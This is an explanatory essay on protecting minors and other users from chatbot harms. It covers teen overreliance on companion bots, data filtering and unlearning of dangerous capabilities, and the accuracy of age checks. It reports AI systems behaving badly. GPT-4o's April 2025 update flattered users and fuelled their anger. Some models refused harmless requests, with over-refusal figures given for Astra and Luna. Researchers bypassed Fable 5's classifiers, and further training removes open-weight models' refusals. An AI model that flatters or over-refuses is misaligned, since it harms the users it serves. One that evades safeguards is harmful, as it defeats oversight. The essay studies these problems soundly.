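Other harm may occur without any single bad reply. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. The posters gave their ages as 13 to 17 and wrote before the company ended open-ended chat for minors. Teenagers often began using the chatbots for support or creative play. Some then became strongly attached, felt distress when they stopped, and went back after trying to quit. They described losing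 sleep, falling behind at school and growing apart from people they knew.

The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "obsess" and "unhealthy," so the study can't show how common these experiences are. But it describes a kind of harm that a test of single replies would miss. A comforting message to a lonely teenager may be harmless by itself, and its effect may depend on how many came before it. OpenAI trains its models to encourage relationships with other people, which may help. A limit on hours addresses lost sleep more directly than training does, because even a good reply at three in the morning keeps the teenager awake.

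### The flattering update of April 2025

Training meant to improve a model can also introduce a new fault. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it has since retired, to make the model's personality feel more intuitive. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

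The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognized that this could endanger people's mental health and encourage risky behavior.

The new reward based on users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because such ratings can favor agreeable answers. In an early public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy being agreed with and later regret the resulting decision, but the rating records only the first reaction.

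Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users over its testers, which it later called the wrong decision. Measuring how much people like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because people like being flattered.

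By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and about two days later it had restored the previous version. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good.

The October 2025 fix had much smaller side effects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the model improved on 12 of the 13 types of harmful content tested, while its score on extremism slipped from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a test of short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small enough that the fix may not have caused them, but a developer that tested only the behavior it meant to change would have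 missed them.

When a new model behaves worse than its predecessor, a company can sometimes compensate with a filter. GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content more often than the model it replaced in ChatGPT, scoring 91% on hard cases compared with the earlier model's 97%. OpenAI still released it, but added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users.

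### Refusing legitimate requests

A model can also become too cautious. Someone who mentions suicide may be writing a novel, studying for an exam or worrying about a friend, and a person in danger may stop talking if the model refuses to engage. OpenAI has tried to reduce blunt refusals with a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to help as far as it safely can, for instance by giving a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details.

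OpenAI's biology tests measured the trade-off between handling dangerous requests safely and answering harmless ones. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. Those figures are for the model without its filters. SecureBio, an outside organization, tested the models with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

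Better training can sometimes reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. In OpenAI's broader safety tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. The evidence is less clear for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, because OpenAI warned that some of Luna's higher scores for resisting manipulation may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. A safety score therefore means little without a matching score for harmless requests. Users can also deliberately get around trained refusals, and OpenAI expects some ways of doing so to exist for any model of this kind.

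### What a lower failure rate means at scale

Training has a large advantage over an age gate because it changes the retrained model's replies to everyone, including adults in crisis and minors whom an age check mistakes for adults. Those minors would still get replies shaped by the model's general training on suicide and self-harm, but not the stricter behavior meant only for users identified as under 18.

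The main objection is that training lowers the rate of bad replies but not to zero, and even a low rate can affect many people on a service as large as ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. According to OpenAI, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. If the share is unchanged, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

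OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in substandard replies but not their original rate. The table below applies that reduction to three possible starting rates, with the simplifying assumption that each of the 1.5 million people gets one reply that matters.

| Assumed share of people who got a bad reply before the fix | People affected each week before | People affected each week after |
|---|---|---|
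| 1% | 15,000 | 5,250 |
| 5% | 75,000 | 26,250 |
| 10% | 150,000 | 52,500 |

The 1.5 million figure is uncertain because, when a problem is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people who don't have it than people who do. A reply can also miss OpenAI's standard by being clumsy without being dangerous.

The same numbers allow a rough comparison with a ban on minors. If one in ten of the people affected in the middle row is under 18, a ban that excluded every minor would prevent 7,500 bad replies a week, while retraining would prevent 48,750, most of them to adults. But after retraining, 2,625 minors a week would still get a bad reply, whereas under a perfect ban no minor would get one from ChatGPT. A developer trying to prevent the most harm overall would start with retraining. If it found the remaining 2,625 cases unacceptable, it would have a reason to restrict access as well, provided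 it could tell which users are minors.

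## When can the harmful capability itself be removed?

Retraining makes bad replies rarer, but the model can still write them. The two main methods that aim to remove the ability itself are data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data, and unlearning, which tries to erase it from a model that has already learned it.

### Leaving dangerous material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch without text on subjects such as engineering viruses, a proxy for knowledge useful to a bioweapon maker. Software first searched each document for blocklisted terms such as "pathogen" and kept the more than 90% that contained few or none. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless,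 which cut the share discarded in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. This two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the biology removed from their training data, and about as well as unfiltered models on general knowledge and common sense. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by later training.

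The attack was still modest. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and running it longer would cost little more. Good data may be the bigger obstacle, since the biology texts came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

More basically, filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well, so a chatbot with web search could look up what it had never learned. The added danger may be small if the user could have run the same search. The researchers could block this route with circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. But no defense they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

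A finer filter can save more of the useful material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The finer filter slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

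The filtered model gave some fluent but false answers about medicine, including one that linked dry lips to cancer. Rathi and Radford trained it to refuse medical questions, which it learned to do better than an unfiltered model did. A developer that skipped this training could replace dangerous answers with wrong ones.

Both experiments used small models. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest current open models have around 400 times as many. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering also has to happen before or during training, so it cannot help with a model already in use.

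### Erasing it afterward

Unlearning starts from a finished model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the goal as removing the influence of chosen "forget data" while preserving performance on the rest. Most methods train the model further on the forget data, often with the usual objective reversed, so that each step makes the model less likely to produce the dangerous text. This takes far less compute than training a new model, but the knowledge tends to come back. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a model that had unlearned medicine by a leading method needed only one-thirteenth as much medical text to relearn it as a model that had never seen the removed words needed to learn it.

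*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) offers an explanation for why older unlearning methods damage ordinary abilities and why later training quickly reverses the unlearning. When a model processes text about viruses, its strongest internal patterns represent broad ideas and common words that harmless text also uses. The older methods mostly alter these shared patterns, which training on similar text soon restores. They leave narrower patterns, such as those for a particular virus strain, largely intact.

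The RepSelect method weakens the shared part of each change before applying it. It calculates how the model's parameters must change to make the dangerous text less likely, then finds the 512 strongest directions in that change. It scales each direction by λ<sub>min</sub>/λ<sub>i</sub>, where λ<sub>i</sub> is its strength and λ<sub>min</sub> is the strength of the weakest of the 512. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size. Most of the remaining change affects material specific to the dangerous subject.

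When the prompt included five worked examples, a version of Meta's Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology through a popular older method scored 51.1% on the biology test, almost the same as the original model's 51.7%. The RepSelect version scored 0.1%, and its scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within one or two percentage points of the original's.

RepSelect also did better than the method Rathi and Radford used for comparison, so the gap between filtering and unlearning may have narrowed. But this result is recent and comes from models of up to about 16 billion parameters. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that most existing methods still trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

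### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model meant for real use. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights (its parameters) and run or alter it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot cut the model's offensive skills amid fears that more autonomous AI would speed up hacking.

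Moonshot noticed that its model got better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

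Moonshot removed some training data to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and this worked a little. The released model solved 81% of the hacking tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The fair comparison is between the two newer versions, because they differ mainly in the removed data. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over Kimi K3 that training had otherwise produced.

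Timing may be one reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the model probably kept whatever K3 already knew about hacking. A filter applied from the start, as in the biology experiments, might have achieved more.

The other reason is that hacking depends heavily on general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form a theory about it, test the theory and recover from mistakes, much as it does when fixing a bug. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, attributes the previous model's shortfall against the best closed models less to gaps in basic security knowledge than to unreliability over long tasks. Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro to be better at long programming tasks, so it was strengthening part of the skill it was trying to limit.

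### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it left the harmful capability in place and used classifiers to reroute risky requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no rerouting. In those sessions, users got essentially the full ability of Mythos 5, the version that a small group of security organizations can use with fewer safeguards.

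In Anthropic's tests, which blocked requests that would otherwise be rerouted, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. Unlike K3.1 Pro, which can fail at a task because it lacks the skill, Fable 5 fails only if a classifier recognizes the request.

Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards, and it restricted foreigners' access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company found that weaker models could do the same work, so the bypass had not exposed Fable 5's special abilities. It restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but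 also interrupted harmless programming more often.

Keeping the skill also lets a developer offer it to people it has vetted. The knowledge needed to make a poison may also help someone make a medicine. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom. Erasing toxicology from a model would take it away from drug researchers as well as poisoners. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for closed models, in which the developer filters the training data and then lets trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. This uses what is otherwise a weakness of filtering, that the model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it in a document.

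A developer can also combine the two approaches. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* that Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, a later model. Anthropic still screens requests to Opus 5, but reroutes them less often than it does with Fable 5.

### Harm from knowledge and harm from conduct

A recipe for a nerve agent is knowledge that depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents, so a developer can look for those documents and leave them out of the training data. Harmful conduct, such as flattery, false intimacy or a careless reply to a suicidal person, uses the same words and social understanding as ordinary help, and it is harmful because of the situation. For example, "You should trust your instincts" may be good advice for someone choosing a college course but dangerous for someone who believes the neighbors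 are poisoning them.

Experiments support this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic content. These models were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting retraining, and earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Rathi and Radford offer a likely reason. A model trained without medical text has rarely seen medical terms, whereas one trained without insults has still seen almost every word used in insults.

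Filtering material about suicide out of the training data could harm people in crisis, because a model that had never read about suicide would probably be worse at noticing indirect hints of it. OpenAI's retraining was partly meant to make ChatGPT notice such hints more often.

Developers can partly remove a model's capability for sexual roleplay. Leaving explicit stories out of the training data would probably make the model worse at writing graphic scenes, including for adults who want them. But a chatbot can court a 13-year-old without explicit language, using the affection, jealousy and secrecy found in ordinary novels. Whether a romantic scene is harmful also depends on the user's age, which the model cannot learn from its training data.

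Filtering training data is more promising for image editing. An image model trained without pictures of naked bodies has little basis for drawing one under someone's clothes. But Grok's users also asked it to put people in bikinis, which a model could learn to do from any clothing catalog. Filtering can't address the lack of consent, because the same edit may be welcome to someone shopping for swimwear and humiliating to a stranger who never agreed to it.

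Persuasion is probably the hardest of these to remove. Swindlers and good doctors both explain, reassure and answer objections, and a chatbot needs the same skills to convince a frightened person to call a friend. A developer can avoid rewarding manipulation during training, which changes how the model tends to behave, but the model will still be able to persuade.

The strongest counterexample comes from Sondej and colleagues, who used RepSelect on behavior as well as knowledge. They trained models to unlearn flattery and abusive answers about animals, pairing each bad example with a harmless one that shared its prompt or context. The table shows the average probability a model gave each token of a correct biology answer or an abusive reply, after unlearning and again after the researchers tried to train the knowledge or behavior back in.

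| Model and target | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hazardous biology | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abusive answers | 12.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, hazardous biology | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, abusive answers | 9.0% | 18.3% |

The abusive text came back much more than the biology did. After retraining, its per-token probability was only about 13% below that of a model that had never unlearned it. The researchers point out that these reductions multiply across tokens, so a particular 50-token answer becomes roughly a thousand times less likely (0.87<sup>50</sup> is about 0.001). But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can be abusive in many others.

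The result is more encouraging for a closed chatbot, because its users can prompt it but cannot retrain it, and unlearning held up well against prompting. With five examples of abusive answers in the prompt, the probability of another was 1.3% for a Llama model treated with RepSelect and 20% for an untreated one. Long conversations pose a similar problem, since earlier bad replies seem to encourage more. Unlearning might therefore help a companion chatbot stay within its limits, though the test involved animal abuse, which is very different from months of false intimacy. The developer would still have to decide which replies are bad and write better ones, as it does for a behavioral fix.

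### Models that cannot be recalled

Removal matters most for open-weight models, because the developer loses its other options at release. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 and install a better classifier because the model runs on computers it controls. Moonshot, which planned to publish K3.1 Pro's full weights by November 4, cannot withdraw copies once people have downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report*, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, warns that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" once weights are public.

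Anyone with the weights can also run the model without classifiers or an age gate, and can train away its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training could consistently undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Those safeguards may already be weak at release. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when British and American government researchers tested it. The skills that remain in the weights at release are therefore a better guide to the risk than how the model behaves.

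This is why Moonshot's 9.5-point cut is worth having, though small. Someone could train K3.1 Pro on security data again, but they would need the data, the expertise and enough computing power for a very large model. The benefit to the public also depends on which other models are available. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's test, at 85.7%, so a hacker put off by the cut could download that instead.

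Moonshot's stated aim was narrower: to avoid advancing the hacking abilities of freely available models beyond their existing limits. It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Those defenders lose some ability when the developer removes hacking data, and no vetting program can restore it only to them.

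Neither method yet solves the problem of harmful conduct by openly released models. A developer can train an open model to be careful with lonely teenagers, but another company can undo this with further training and build a companion app on the result.

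## How accurately can a service tell minors from adults?

Developers cannot yet reliably remove all harmful behavior from a model, even by retraining it, so some keep minors away from the riskiest features instead. This works only if the service knows which users are minors. An age check can make two kinds of error. It can treat a person under 18 as an adult, and this *missed minor* keeps access that the company meant to withhold. It can also treat an adult as a minor, and this *misflagged adult* loses part of the service or has to prove their age to get it back.

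Companies assess age by asking for a birth date, inferring age from behavior, estimating it from a face, or checking a document or digital identity. Most checks produce an estimate or a score, and the company chooses how sure to be before treating someone as an adult. A stricter threshold misses fewer minors but wrongly flags more adults as minors.

### Asking for a birth date

At sign-up, the user enters a birth date or ticks a box, and the service accepts the answer without checking it. This method needs only one piece of data, doesn't exclude people who lack identity documents, and rarely mistakes an adult for a minor. But it misses any child who claims to be an adult, and *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age checks in chatbots, points out that children often lie about their age. The error rate depends on how much children want access, so it probably rises as a company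 restricts minors more.

Declared ages also don't help if the service never asks for them. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, notes that people can use ChatGPT without registering and Google's Gemini without a Google account.

A company can also check only the declarations that look suspicious. Meta uses facial age estimation when someone tries to change their date of birth, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). The scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products, ran the trial with funding from the Australian government. Meta's approach spares most users a check, but it misses children who gave a false date when they signed up and never change it.

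### Inferring age from behavior

Age inference relies on facts that correlate with age, such as purchases, school-related questions or the hours when someone is online, and it needs a continuing record of what a person does. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E*, the volume on inference, considers how the method performs for people with limited identity documents or digital histories, about whom it has little information.

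OpenAI's age prediction is the best-known example among chatbots. It uses the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, the user's stated age and changes in usage over time. OpenAI is using the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy. When the system has too little information or its prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the teen experience. With this default, OpenAI accepts misclassifying more adults in order to miss fewer minors.

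After the worldwide rollout in January 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from paying adult subscribers who had been put in teen mode. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers could all trigger the restrictions. These are weak signals, since plenty of adults stay up late and parents and teachers ask about teenagers' concerns. The complaints show that the feature mistakes some adults for minors, but not how often.

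OpenAI's announcement of the rollout gave no error rates. The 12% figure for missed minors comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting on adult mode, which Keegan summarizes in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. It applies to one stage of the system's development, and OpenAI has kept refining the system since. To judge the system's accuracy, an outsider would also need to know how often it mistakes adults for minors. A system that misses 12% of minors could be misflagging one adult in a hundred or one in five, depending on how well it distinguishes the two groups and where OpenAI has set the threshold.

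Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors, and its system misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors. The 5% rate is only illustrative. The system would flag 88 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults, so about a third of its 133 flags would be wrong. The table compares this case with a stricter threshold and with a service that has fewer minors.

| 1,000 accounts | Minors missed | Adults misflagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
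|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minors; 12% missed, 5% of adults misflagged | 12 | 45 | 34% |
| 100 minors; stricter threshold, 5% missed, 12% of adults misflagged | 5 | 108 | 53% |
| 20 minors; 12% missed, 5% of adults misflagged | 2 or 3 | 49 | 74% |

In the second row, the company protects seven more minors but misflags 63 more adults. Whether that is worth it depends on what each group loses. Many people would accept the exchange if a flag only blocks graphic violence until the user sends a selfie, but they might not if it closes the account. The third row uses the same system as the first, but most of its flags are wrong because so few of the service's users are minors. A system that works tolerably for a companion app popular with teenagers could do badly on a chatbot sold mainly to offices.

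### What a conversation gives away

Chatbots can get clues to a user's age that most websites lack, because a child may mention a grade, a teacher or a favorite cartoon in conversation. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested whether five popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity) could work out a user's age from such remarks, and whether the companies acted on that information.

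The researchers wrote messages to match ages 5, 7, 9 and 11, with smaller sets for teenagers and adults. Some messages stated the user's age or school grade. Others hinted at the age through arithmetic problems from a particular grade or questions about television shows for that age group. Messages for the younger children included misspelled words. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers used software to run 1,050 scripted conversations with the chatbots, asking them directly to estimate the user's age.

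When the messages included the user's age, the chatbots estimated it correctly 93% to 99% of the time. When the messages contained only hints, accuracy started at 19% and rose to 42% as the hints accumulated. Ordinary chat is therefore a poor basis for an age check in the first few minutes, but it may become useful over weeks.

All five companies' policies barred children under 13, except on Google accounts supervised by a parent. Yet none of the five chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child or took any other action. Some chatbots insisted that the user was not a child while replying in childish language, with emojis and slang. They also estimated an age more readily when the user seemed to be a teenager or an adult.

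The probable explanation is that the model that writes the replies cannot close an account, and nobody has connected what it detects to the system that can. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* includes a working prototype of such a connection, so building one is feasible. The law may discourage companies from doing so. COPPA, the main US law on children's online privacy, applies to a general-audience service once it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data, and a company that looks harder for children acquires more of that knowledge.

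The audit's conversations averaged fewer than five exchanges, so it would have missed any account reviews that companies carry out days later. Most of the testing period also came before OpenAI announced its rollout of age prediction on January 20, and real children may reveal more or less than a script does. Still, a chatbot doesn't need more accurate age detection to respond when a user writes "I am 9 years old."

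### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation uses software to estimate a person's age from a selfie or short video. The software, trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, analyzes features such as skin texture and bone structure and compares its estimate with a cutoff. It does not need to identify the person, and most of the products in the Australian trial deleted the image afterward. A check typically took 40 seconds or less. The method cannot check people who have no working camera or refuse to use one, and it works less well on some faces than others.

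The trial ran more than 27,000 facial image tests. The best products were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years, and the average error for teenagers across products was mostly between two and three years. These errors are larger than the one-year difference between 17 and 18.

To keep out nearly all 17-year-olds, a service has to require an estimated age well above 18. Suppose a product's estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true age, with a standard deviation of three years (an average error of about 2.4 years). Someone aged 17 and a half would then get an estimate of 18 or more about 43% of the time, 21 or more about 12% of the time, and 25 or more about 0.6% of the time.

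Real errors don't follow a bell curve so neatly. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing series of tests by the US standards institute NIST and is updated with new results. By August 2025 the tests covered 33 algorithms and used photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. On immigration office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from the company Regula had an average error of only 2.2 years. Yet it judged 2.4% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, four times the share in the bell-curve example.

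Some people look older than they are, and a second photograph may not help them. The NIST researchers also tried the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who photographs himself every day. Estimates typically shifted by one to three years between consecutive pictures, and they were usually too high. Taking several pictures would smooth out the daily variation but wouldn't correct the overestimate. Glasses, smiles, frowns and picture quality also affected the estimates. An algorithm from Yoti, a British age-check company, had an average error of 2.4 years on arrest photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border crossings, which are probably more like a selfie taken in a dim bedroom.

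A service with a buffer sorts people into three groups. In an example from the Age Check Certification Scheme, the service accepts anyone who appears to be 21 or older, refuses anyone who appears to be under 15, and asks everyone in between for other evidence. NIST measures a simpler version, in which anyone who appears younger than a cutoff, such as 25, must go through another check. The table shows how algorithms from two of the better-known companies performed on immigration office photographs.

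| Algorithm and cutoff | 17-year-olds accepted as adults | 18-year-olds sent to another check | Adults aged 18 to 71 sent to another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula, 25 | 2.4% | 96.0% | 12.6% |
| Regula, 28 | 0.5% | 99.2% | 19.0% |
| Yoti, 25 | 6.7% | 91.3% | 9.2% |
| Yoti, 28 | 1.9% | 97.6% | 15.2% |

The last column counts each year of age equally, which makes the method look better than it is for any service with a young audience. A buffer wide enough to stop most 17-year-olds also stops almost every 18-year-old. Facial estimation mainly saves people over 30 from having to show a document.

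The buffer a service needs depends on the product. The Australian trial concluded that wrongful acceptances at an 18+ gate become rare once the estimated age reaches 21 or 22. In NIST's tests, however, algorithms with a cutoff of 22 accepted between 1.5% and 50% of minors, with a median of about 9%. Those rates are averages that give more weight to older teenagers. The two sets of results may differ partly because the trial concentrated on mature products while NIST accepts prototypes. A company that buys an age check should look at the results for that product. The trial also found that some buyers did not know how to set the threshold.

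The newest algorithms are more accurate. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm in NIST's May 15, 2026 results, from the German company Dermalog, wrongly passed 1.7% of minors at a cutoff age of 25, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

Age gates are even less accurate at younger ages. Without a buffer, products in the Australian trial accepted 63% of 12-year-olds at a 13+ gate and refused 24% of 13-year-olds. At a 16+ gate, they accepted 73% of 15-year-olds and refused 14% of 16-year-olds, and those figures exclude two products that performed consistently poorly. Products that accept most children a year too young are probably overestimating children's ages. The trial suggested that a service with a minimum age of 13 might need to require an estimated age of 16. That would send many 13-year-olds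 to a second check, and few of them have a document to prove their age.

### Whose age the software gets wrong

Errors become more common as minors approach 18. At a cutoff of 25, the Yoti algorithm accepted 1% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds. An average over all minors can therefore understate the error rate for older teenagers, who are the most likely to try to pass the check.

Sex also makes a large difference. The same algorithm classified 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia as 25 or older, but only 2% of boys born there. For East Africa the figures were 11% and about 1%, and for Eastern Europe 5% and less than 1%. Because the samples were small, the girls' figures have a margin of error of two or three percentage points. Hanaoka and colleagues found that most algorithms let through more girls than boys, though a few did the opposite for some groups.

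An algorithm that tends to overestimate women's ages should also misflag fewer women as minors. Consistent with this, a new algorithm from the identity company Entrust wrongly turned back 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men in May 2026 results. Average errors for some groups of women have also become fairly small. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that the lowest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years in February 2026.

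NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity instead of measuring skin tone. Its researchers consider skin tone technically difficult to recover from photographs, and they expect the algorithms to respond to many other facial features. The Australian trial classified skin tone on a six-point scale from dermatology. The average error was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. Darker skin reflects less light, which gives the software less detail, and the photographs used for training have often included too few dark-skinned people.

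The trial rated this gap acceptable under a rule of thumb from American employment law, which allows a group's result to differ from the average by about a fifth. The error for the darkest skin types was 11% above average. However, Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for an age gate, because it does not count the large overestimates that let minors through. The trial also reported more wrongful acceptances among people with darker skin.

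The Guardian reanalyzed the age assurance trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or Southeast Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial had found no consistent evidence of worse results for Indigenous Australians, but by its own account it had tested too few of them to be sure. On balance, the claim that these products are equally accurate for all groups is not well supported.

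### Checking a document or digital identity

Verification relies on an existing record of the user's date of birth. The user typically photographs a passport or driver's license, software checks that it looks genuine and reads the date, and a selfie shows whether the user is the person pictured. A bank, phone company or government digital identity can instead confirm that someone is over 18. Koh reports that credit card information also counts as verification in Singapore, where app stores have had to keep under-18s from downloading apps such as dating services since April 2026.

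The date of birth on an ID card is exact, so the service needs no buffer and can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Errors occur when someone uses a forged card or an older sibling's genuine one, or when the photograph is so old that the software rejects the card's owner. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C*, on verification, therefore covers resistance to circumvention as well as accuracy.

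Verification also shuts out people who lack suitable identity documents. In Australia, Indigenous people, recent migrants and young people are less likely than others to hold official identification. An 18-year-old who has never learned to drive or traveled abroad may be unable to prove online that they are an adult.

Companies can reduce these problems by using several methods in sequence. OpenAI infers an age for everyone, asks for a selfie only from people who dispute the result, and has Persona request an official ID in some of those cases. In the example with 1,000 accounts, a company using this sequence would ask 45 adults for evidence instead of 900. But the adults whom OpenAI's system mistakes for teenagers are probably younger than average, and a face check with a wide buffer is least able to clear young adults. Many of them may still have to show an ID.

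An appeal can also undo some correct decisions. Suppose all 88 minors whom the system caught were 17 and tried the selfie check. If the check performed like the Yoti algorithm with a cutoff of 25, about six would pass as adults without cheating, raising the number of missed minors from 12 to 18.

### The cost in privacy

Age checks make adults reveal something about themselves to use a service that is legal for them. This matters more than usual with chatbots, because people discuss illness, sex and suicide with them and may not want their name or face linked to those conversations. The adults who must hand over a picture are the ones OpenAI's system has wrongly flagged as minors. When it began making these errors, one user called it a "Great way to force people to upload selfies," and another threatened to cancel.

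Some critics object less to any single age check than to people getting used to being checked. *Age assurance technology trial final report released*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, suggests that the government aims to get the public used to using digital ID everywhere. Inferring age from behavior avoids documents but also reduces privacy, since it becomes more accurate by watching people more closely and for longer.

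One safeguard is to limit what the chatbot company receives. TechRadar reports that OpenAI says it never sees the selfie or ID, that Persona returns only a yes or no, and that the data is deleted after verification. If these promises are kept, the picture stays separate from the user's conversations, but the user cannot check that the data was deleted.

At least two companies in the Australian trial offered facial estimation that runs entirely on the user's phone, so the picture never leaves it. A French company, Needemand, analyzes hand movements instead of faces. In school tests, its method rarely misclassified minors as adults, although the trial rated such methods as less mature than facial estimation.

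Reusable tokens extend the same idea. A person verifies their age once on their own device, which then gives each service only a flag such as "over 18," so the chatbot company doesn't learn their name or birth date. The industry has started to build shared systems of this kind. Biometric Update reports that Persona has joined OpenAge, a reusable age check that the Singapore company k-ID launched in November 2025.

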